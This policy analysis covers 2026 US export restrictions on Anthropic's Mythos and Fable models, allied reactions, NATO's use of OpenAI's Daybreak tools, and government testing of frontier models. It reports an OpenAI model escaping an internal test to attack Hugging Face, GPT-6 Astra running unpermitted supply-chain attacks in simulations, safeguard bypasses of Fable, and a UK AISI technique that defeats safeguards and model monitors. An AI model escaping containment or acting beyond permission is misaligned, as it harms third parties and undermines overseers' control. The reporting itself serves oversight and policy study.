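The second provision is a poor match for a worldwide ban. Someone in an allied country could pass the model's answers to Russia, but Lutnick did not explain in his letter why that risk justified shutting out every user in Canada or Japan. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he also did not describe which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

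The first provision suits a worldwide ban better, but the act requires an interagency review and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had taken these steps. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume.

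Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered part of this at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary, because "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. His answer explains how such letters usually work, but not whether the department could also skip the steps attached to the 2018 act's emerging-technology power.

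### When access counts as an export

Export rules assume that a thing moves from one country to another. Anthropic's models stay on servers, and customers abroad send prompts over the internet and receive answers. They never see the weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border while the technology itself stays at home.

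If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If an Indian engineer opens controlled design files in San Francisco, for example, that counts as an export to India. US citizens and lawful residents are not foreign persons under the regulations, even if they also hold another country's passport.

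The deemed-export rule fits some of Anthropic's own staff reasonably well. An employee who can handle the weights has access to the complete model, and giving someone the weights probably counts as a release of technology. A customer who types a question into Fable gets much less, so to cover customers the department had to treat each use of the model as a release of the model.

BIS had previously taken the opposite view of remote software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated the use of a program over the internet as outside export controls, as long as the provider did not hand over technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June. A 2016 BIS rule also states that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer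 Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, although legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt.

The government's best reply involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of copying its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, access is closer to a transfer of technology than it looks. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as a deemed export.

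The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answers could count as controlled technology if someone needed them to develop a controlled item. This might cover an answer containing essential details of a restricted weapon, for example. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and named no such item.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Such legal doubts did little to help foreign users at the time. Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, which gave the company reason to comply before contesting the order. Anthropic removed the models within hours, before any court could have considered the question.

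Mayer Brown describes a more orderly alternative in which BIS publishes a temporary classification that defines, in technical terms, which models need a licence. Companies and allied governments would then know in advance which models were restricted.

### Washington's claim to control a dangerous capability

Anthropic itself considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, which supports the government's concern. Only filters separate Mythos 5 from Fable, which anyone could buy. If the filters fail, a hostile intelligence service can use an ordinary account to get capabilities that Glasswing reserves for vetted defenders. The government can restore access later if it cut it off by mistake, but it cannot recall an exploit that someone has already obtained.

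Kessler told the House that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risk. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. According to Axios, the administration also said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's warning. InfoQ (2026) reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. This suggests that the government was more likely halting the product until it was fixed than trying to keep it from allies permanently.

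Another report said a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter, according to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. If the group did gain access, that would be a much stronger reason for the order than Amazon's finding.

However, Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with weaker models and reports that they could identify the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, blocking Fable did not keep that ability from China. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers examined Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes the order harder to explain, because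 Kessler had pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which has a product to defend, and it concerns only one report. The company concedes that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse and that someone will probably find a much broader bypass eventually. So the government's general worry is sound, but it has given outsiders little reason to think it needed to act on 12 June.

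Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. But OpenAI also had to limit a release. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners that the government had approved. The government was evidently worried about this class of model and not just about Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's.

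The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be before a government steps in. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They propose scoring a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes and how easily others can learn it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. A common scale would shorten the next dispute, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies cutting off other countries.

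### The "trusted partners" talks in Evian

The G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the order. Three diplomats told Reuters that delegates spoke with Lutnick and other US representatives around the opening dinner about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use models from firms such as Anthropic to build stronger defences against rivals like China.

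If governments could qualify as trusted partners, Germany's might be able to extend access to water companies and hospitals that Anthropic did not know about. If only companies qualified, the scheme would look much like Glasswing, except that Washington would choose the members. The diplomats did not say which models partners would get, with what filters, or whether Washington could remove a partner without notice.

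President Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. He told the Americans that wider access was in their own interest, because nobody would buy US AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems. A flaw that a European bank cannot find may therefore also affect an American bank. No European bank had access to Mythos at that point.

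The summit's joint statement gave finance ministries, regulators and cybersecurity experts a different task, which was to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. One of the diplomats had said beforehand not to expect a statement about trusted partners.

The phrase appeared again nine days later in Lutnick's second letter, but there it referred to American organisations. When he lifted the controls on 30 June, he also removed the ban that the G7 scheme was supposed to grant exemptions from. Foreign access to Mythos did not resume automatically. Although a licence was no longer required, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government that day on when its international Glasswing partners could return.

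Access could take months to arrange, as it did for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Anthropic first offered it access in late May, and the two sides then negotiated over what the agency could do with the model, a process that the June order complicated further. ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Financial Times' report in June that it already had access was evidently premature. On 1 September, Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners only, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. ENISA's agreement did not include it. UK AISI, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter. It is not clear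 whether Anthropic or the US government decided this.

In July CNBC reported that the White House might begin to approve which companies receive early access to new models. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and described all cooperation as voluntary, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Kessler's evidence to the House suggests that cooperation is not entirely voluntary. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the framework that President Trump set up in June.

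### The ministers' promise in Sydney

The home affairs, interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In their communiqué, reproduced in full in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security. The United States, whose order had cut off the other four countries in June, thus acknowledged in writing that access was a shared security interest.

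The commitment is weaker than it first appears. The ministers set no deadline and named no model or list of users. Their promise was about industry, although a government had caused the interruption in June. They did not rule out another order or agree to warn each other of one. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, is not part of this group of ministries, so a British minister relying on the text in the next dispute would have to persuade a department that had not negotiated it.

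The ministers discussed which characteristics might mean a model needs more government scrutiny, but went no further on the subject. If the five governments agreed on which abilities call for extra scrutiny, an ally could anticipate a restriction and prepare for it. The ministers also compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency.

Mythos 5.1 came out six days after the meeting, but UK AISI reportedly did not have it, an early disappointment for anyone expecting "timely" access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who works on AI regulation, said in November that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from its Five Eyes partners and that Australia should get priority access to the best American tools. Australian security agencies had been among those shut out, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI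 Access for Australia*.

### Dependence and what allies can do about it

Allies complain that they can lose a defence overnight if another government controls it, as happened with two models in June. The damage was limited because customers had used the models for only three days, and because Anthropic's older models and all of its competitors' models kept working. Flaws that defenders had already fixed also stayed fixed. A similar order in two or three years could do much more harm, because power companies and banks may by then have built a model into their daily monitoring. The complaint is therefore mainly about what allies should rely on in future.

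The European Commission had begun to answer that question before the order. It had announced plans for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would give Europe its own capacity to train models, and proposed laws to strengthen domestic cloud, AI and chip companies. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the June episode confirmed existing European worries and added to the case for companies such as Mistral, the French model developer. The paper also mentions that the domestic intelligence services of France and Germany have replaced Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with European suppliers. Those decisions fit the same policy, but they concern a different kind of software, and nothing indicates that the order caused them.

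Critics say Europe is years behind its American rivals. According to the German Marshall Fund analysis, full independence is unachievable, and the likely outcome is a division of labour in which home-grown systems handle national security data and American technology continues to serve most businesses. Under that arrangement, a weaker model that nobody else can switch off may be worth having. Cheap open-weight models had already reproduced many of Mythos's findings, so a European model could be useful to defenders without matching the frontier. It would help least against an attacker using a frontier model to look for flaws that only such a model can find.

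Chinese models are another alternative. They reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and no American order can disable a downloaded copy. European security agencies have obvious reasons not to build their defences on them. Ordinary companies may be more willing to use them, especially if they have just seen an American supplier become unavailable for two and a half weeks.

Allies that bargained together could use their position in the chip supply chain, since American AI companies depend on chips whose production runs through Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. According to the German Marshall Fund analysis, no export regime for frontier AI can work without these countries. It recommends a coalition that agrees on access, safety requirements and controls, starting with a transatlantic working group that could settle disputes over export controls. Existing international export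 regimes decide by consensus and update their lists too slowly for frontier AI.

The allies would find this leverage awkward to use as a threat. A Dutch ban on selling chipmaking machines to American customers would hurt a Dutch company and delay the models that Dutch defenders want. The leverage is more promising as part of an exchange in which the allies help keep advanced chips from adversaries and Washington promises notice, reasons and a way to appeal before it cuts anyone off. The Commission's July action plan, which aims to create structured mechanisms for secure access to advanced models, could give Europe a common position in such talks.

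Macron's commercial argument may carry more weight in Washington than appeals to solidarity. The Commerce Department runs a programme to promote exports of American AI, and in March it opened a centre in San Francisco to help AI companies sell abroad, according to *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026). Foreign buyers will ask the centre's sales staff about the department's June order cutting off foreign users.

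Australia is considering a closer tie instead. It is one of a few countries that Anthropic is examining as a second location for training its models, and David Wroe of Good Ancestors said that hosting the training infrastructure would be very much in Australia's interest. Hosting would bring investment and perhaps some influence over the company, but the models would still be subject to American law. The Commerce Department could probably restrict the transfer of a model's weights to an Australian data centre on firmer legal ground than it had in June, because such a transfer is much closer to an ordinary export than answering an Australian's prompt from a server in the United States.

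## NATO's use of OpenAI's cyberdefence tools

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was giving NATO's core institutions access to Daybreak, its programme of AI tools for cyber defenders. The announcement coincided with NATO Edge, a technology conference in Izmir, Turkey, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. NATO gets the tools through its technology agency, the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA). The work was already under way, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, including both the text the models read and the text they produce.

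The figure measures volume and does not directly show how well the tools defend a network, as Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) points out. An AI agent uses more tokens each time it rereads the same files, for example. OpenAI did not say how many flaws NATO had found or repaired, and it published no contract terms with the announcement. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reported that Dylan Browne, NCIA's director general, praised the models but also said wider use would help the agency learn about their costs and evaluate competing products. NATO therefore seems to regard OpenAI as its current supplier, but not necessarily its permanent one.

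OpenAI also supported the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence organises. Participants built AI agents for cyber operations, worked with them and evaluated the results.

### From reviewing code to testing a fix

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026, a month after Anthropic started Project Glasswing. According to Clubic's *Daybreak*, Anthropic supplied a model, whereas OpenAI supplied tools that connect to the customer's code. The main tool is Codex Security, an AI agent that works through a program in several steps.

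The tool first reads the source code and drafts a threat model, which describes what an attacker might want and how they could get in. The user can edit this model. The tool then looks for weaknesses along those routes. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find a flaw typical of those a code review can catch. Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws, did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker with an old link could have reset the password and taken over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

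Investigating suspicious activity requires different material, such as logs, alerts and files that may contain malware. OpenAI's Daybreak Defense Factory investigates findings from across a customer's security products. OpenAI has published less evidence for this work than for code review. The tests in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) cover finding flaws and writing exploits, but not tracing an intruder through a network.

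Codex Security tries to confirm a suspected flaw by running realistic attacks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. This can be difficult because a bug may be harmless until an attacker combines it with another. OpenAI gives an example from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program used that number as a position in an array, an attacker could read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. Another barrier would normally contain the damage, but OpenAI's model also found a way past it. The company's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the vulnerability.

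Codex Security also writes a patch, tests it in isolation and sends evidence to the customer for auditing. A human makes the final check, according to *OpenAI étend Daybreak avec Codex Security et GPT-5.5-Cyber*. That check matters because a patch for a false alarm may break code that had no flaw.

### Who gets the less restricted functions

OpenAI's filters block many cyber requests, including legitimate ones. Since August the company has relaxed the restrictions for approved users at two access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's help page on the rules compares both levels with ordinary access.

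| Access level | What the user gets | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with all safeguards | Code review, patching, threat modelling |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on the most capable ones, such as GPT-6 Astra | Sorting vulnerability reports, analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on general models, including Astra, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber; the newer GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, vulnerability research |

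Blue access makes little difference to the most sensitive requests. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out tasks such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. OpenAI's own test measures compliance more than skill, but the results suggest that a team that needs working exploits has to obtain Red access.

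Applicants describe their organisation, their security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion should favour agencies that share their findings. None of the published criteria concerns nationality or alliance membership. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. Approved organisations must still enable the functions for particular staff or projects, and OpenAI monitors their use.

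Approved users may not share their access with outsiders, so NCIA's access does not automatically cover the national networks of NATO's 32 members. A member government must apply for its own access or buy a product from one of OpenAI's partners. These partners had announced more than 35 products and services by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. OpenAI did not disclose NATO's access level in its November announcement.

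### ENISA and the national agencies

OpenAI's arrangements in Europe began with an offer to the European Commission in May 2026. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for the company, wrote to the Commission and said that OpenAI was also contacting member states, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic was then under pressure to give EU institutions access to Mythos. The EU obtained access to OpenAI's tools in July.

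ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. In November it also published a review with CERT-EU, the team that protects EU institutions from cyberattacks. The two bodies used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to examine 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them.

The 95% figure is much better than Renaud Lifchitz, technical director of the security firm Enforcis, had suggested in May. He said that AI tools of this kind produced 20 to 30% false positives and missed about 80% of real flaws. His figures came from older models, such as GPT-4o, so they may be out of date. However, the 95% figure covers only false positives, because maintainers can confirm or reject the issues they receive but cannot count the flaws that the models missed. It also combines results from several companies'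 models, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's performed on their own.

CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the work, tested each finding on real systems and coordinated disclosure with MikroTik. The company released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. This is the most useful published result from the European arrangements, because routers carry other people's traffic and the agency checked that the fixes worked.

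OpenAI has also provided its cyber models to France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and to its German counterpart, but the company's announcement lists no results from either. Ukraine, which is not in NATO, uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure.

If these agencies all scan the same open-source software, they may send duplicate reports to the volunteers who maintain it. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were finding the same flaws with the same AI tools. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Allied agencies could reduce the load by agreeing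 which of them examines each project.

Fixes are also slow to reach users. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reported that 45% of IT service management providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These firms run systems for other organisations, so one slow provider can leave many customers exposed.

### What an alliance has to settle first

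NATO's own agreement with OpenAI may contain special terms. Daybreak's general access rules leave most of an alliance's questions open.

| Question | Answer in Daybreak's published access rules |
|---|---|
| Where does OpenAI process the data? | None |
| May users submit classified material? | None |
| Can staff of many nationalities use the tools? | Partial: administrators can limit access to chosen staff and projects, but no rule concerns nationality |
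| Who keeps logs, and for how long? | Partial: customers do not automatically get an option under which OpenAI retains no data |
| Who pays if something goes wrong? | Partial: customers are responsible for staying within their approved use, but no rule covers the cost of damage |
| What happens if service stops? | Partial: OpenAI guarantees no access, even under a contract, and describes no fallback |

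#### Data location and classified material

The model must receive a program's code to review it, and details of machines and users to investigate an intrusion. Clubic noted in May that European operators of critical infrastructure would depend on models hosted across the Atlantic. OpenAI also offers some Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, but its access rules do not list the countries where either company processes the data. OpenAI would remain subject to American law even if the servers were in Europe.

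In the published European successes, the agencies could study the products without revealing much about their own networks, because Vulnerability-Lookup is open source and anyone can buy a MikroTik router. NATO's logs and internal code are more sensitive, which makes this problem harder for NATO.

Using Daybreak on classified networks would also be difficult because governments usually keep them separate from the internet, while Daybreak's models normally run on a company's servers. NATO would have to either keep classified material away from the service or have a copy of the model installed in a secure facility. In March, OpenAI was considering an arrangement for NATO's unclassified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had initially suggested a wider scope, but a spokesperson corrected him, according to Techzine's *After Pentagon deal OpenAI sets its sights on NATO*. The November partnership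 may not have the same limit. Even if it does, the service could still handle sensitive information, such as a list of unpatched flaws in an ordinary email system, which could be very useful to an attacker.

#### Staff and logs

Administrators can give particular roles or groups access to Daybreak, so NATO could restrict it to people with the right clearance. But the US order against Anthropic in June was based on nationality. If a similar order covered OpenAI, an American analyst at NCIA could keep working while a Belgian colleague lost access. NATO would need to know in advance whether the US would exempt NATO staff, and whether contractors count as the "external users" that OpenAI excludes.

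NATO can use logs to reconstruct what an agent read, ran and changed. OpenAI also has reason to examine this activity, because someone could misuse an approved account. But anyone who broke into OpenAI might learn NATO's weak points from its records. To avoid this, a customer can seek a separate Zero Data Retention arrangement, which for GPT-6 Cyber also requires setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's access rules for Daybreak do not specify a retention period, unlike Anthropic's rules for Mythos.

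#### Damage and liability

A faulty patch could shut down a network, and an agent could attack a system it was not authorised to access. In July OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up, according to Rinke (2026), in *Bundesregierung*. The company advises Daybreak customers to keep security work away from sensitive production systems and the open internet, and to review an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. These precautions make an accident less likely, but they leave open who would pay for the damage if one occurred.

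Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said in October that AI providers had paid far too little attention to security. She wanted them to prevent uncontrolled attacks by their systems or answer for the consequences, and warned that questions of liability could follow, according to dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. Germany is also a customer, so it has a practical reason to settle liability before an accident.

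#### A fallback

NATO needs a fallback because a US order could cut off OpenAI's service without warning, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. A second American supplier would have helped those customers. ENISA has a second supplier to turn to, having tested both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by September, but this would not help if an order applied to all advanced American models.

Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told Clubic in June that France's security qualification for cloud services can counter some "kill switch" risks but cannot guarantee access if a government blocks the export of the technology. He favoured developing national or European alternatives without trying to become self-sufficient in everything.

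Ordinary product changes can also interrupt work. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, and approval for one model does not always extend to its successor. NATO would therefore need time to test a replacement. It would also need staff who can do the most urgent work without a model.

### Tools that any ally can run

Open-source tools are another fallback, because an ally can keep its own copy. DARPA encouraged their development through its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported the contest, according to Babel's *OpenAI співпрацює з Пентагоном у сфері кібербезпеки*.

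The organisers planted flaws in software for the competing systems to find, though the systems could also discover real ones. Planted flaws make it possible to measure what a system misses, which the ENISA review could not do, but they may be easier to find than mistakes that have survived years of human inspection. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 vulnerabilities across 54 million lines of code in four hours, according to Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*. This shows that automated discovery could work at scale before Daybreak existed, but the result cannot be compared directly with the 95% figure from Europe, which measures how many reports were correct rather than how many flaws were found.

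The competitors' tools are now open source, but an ally that downloads one still depends on a commercial supplier if the tool sends queries to that supplier's model. To avoid this, the ally has to combine the tool with an open-weight model on its own computers. It can then choose where to process data, which staff may use the system and how long to keep logs. It could also install the system on a classified network, and no foreign supplier could switch it off. But the ally has to buy the computing power, maintain the software and deal with the consequences of any mistakes itself. Small countries may find that harder than applying to OpenAI, unless several of them share a system.

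Open-weight models are also less capable than the best commercial ones. In July 2026, ENISA expected them to match the frontier models of the time within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026). By then, between April and July 2027, the leading companies will probably have moved further ahead. Attackers will also be able to download the same open-weight models. An open-weight system can still be a useful fallback without matching the best commercial product.

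The European Commission is pursuing both options. In its July action plan, it urges organisations to start using available models, including open-source ones, to find and fix flaws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) reported that the Commission also plans, by the end of 2026, to launch a contest for AI tools that repair vulnerabilities and to set criteria with ENISA for European bodies' access to advanced models. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are building a secure platform where they can test models without exposing real systems. Running commercial and open-weight models on the same tasks there could show allies how much protection they would lose by switching to a model they control.

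## How British and American institutes test companies' models

UK AISI and CAISI test many frontier models before release. They measure what a model can do, such as how far it gets when told to attack a computer network, and look for ways around its safeguards. Governments therefore don't have to rely on the company's own claims about its model. The companies take part voluntarily. Most other allied governments have no comparable access, so they often depend on these two institutes for information about new American models before release.

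### The agreements with companies

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the purpose of these agreements as evaluations before release and other research. CAISI may also test models after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

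UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. Its collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguard testing dates from 5 May 2026, the day of CAISI's announcement.

### From access to publication

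A test starts when the company gives the institute access to a working version of the model, often a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through development. The company may keep training the model during the test.

The form of access depends on what the institute wants to learn. To find out what a model can do, testers need a version without filters, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused. Anthropic's attack challenges for Claude Opus 5.5 showed that filters can make a very large difference. To test the safeguards, the institute needs the version that customers will use. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how both institutes did this kind of work in 2025 with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave them deep access to their systems. UK AISI has since published an automated technique that defeats even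 the best-defended systems, and also attacks the monitoring programs that companies use to catch misbehaving models.

The cyber tests are either capture-the-flag tasks or cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and working out what a compiled program does, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A cyber range is much longer, because the model has to combine many of these skills to take over a whole simulated network.

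The institute reports weaknesses to the company, which can repair them before release. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Some of this work continues after release, as it did with Claude Fable's safeguards in June.

The public usually gets a summary after the company has announced the model. UK AISI's summaries of its cyber tests include scores, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the main limitations, but they appear too late to influence the release. On 28 September, for instance, more than three weeks after OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported that the model carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without permission, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their victims through software they trust.

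### What the institutes cannot do

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Parliament would have to pass a law to give it that power. The institute cannot block a release either. CAISI also depends on voluntary access under Executive Order 14409.

Companies still face more pressure to work with CAISI than with UK AISI. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which showed in June that it could use export controls to stop a model's distribution. A company that refuses to work with CAISI has to consider how the rest of the department will react. UK AISI can offer expertise and a respected outside opinion, but it has no similar threat behind it.

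A successful test does not give a company much certainty. The US government reportedly helped to test Anthropic's Fable, then restricted it. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI also had early access to the model. Amazon later found a bypass that neither test had ruled out. Testers with limited time will miss some weaknesses, so even two government tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

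### The 32-step range

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company. Its network has about 20 machines in four connected parts. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

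Anthropic later supplied a newer checkpoint. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, one more than in the institute's first report on that model.

#### How little ten attempts settle

Three successes in ten do not mean that the model's true success rate is 30%. A model that succeeds half the time will sometimes have an unlucky series, just as a fair coin sometimes lands on heads only three times in ten. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

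(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the Wilson interval is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for so few attempts. If a model failed all ten, that method would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if success were impossible, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 28%.

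| Model | When reported, in 2026 | Completed attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | Late April or early May | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Strongest closed models tested by summer | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 31% to 83% and 40% to 89% |
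| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

Chance could explain the increase from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If the versions were equally good and 9 of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the first version could not finish, is better evidence that it had improved.

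A hundred attempts with 30 successes would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40%. But each attempt on The Last Ones may use up to 100 million tokens. At Mythos Preview's launch price of $25 per million input tokens, a hundred full attempts would cost at least $250,000, although the institute may not pay the list price. UK AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing time on results that are still uncertain.

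Ten attempts are enough for some purposes. One success proves that the model can carry out the whole attack, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If the true success rate is 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. That chance is about 44% at the low end of the interval and 99% at the high end. Even the low estimate should worry the owner of a network as weak as the simulated one.

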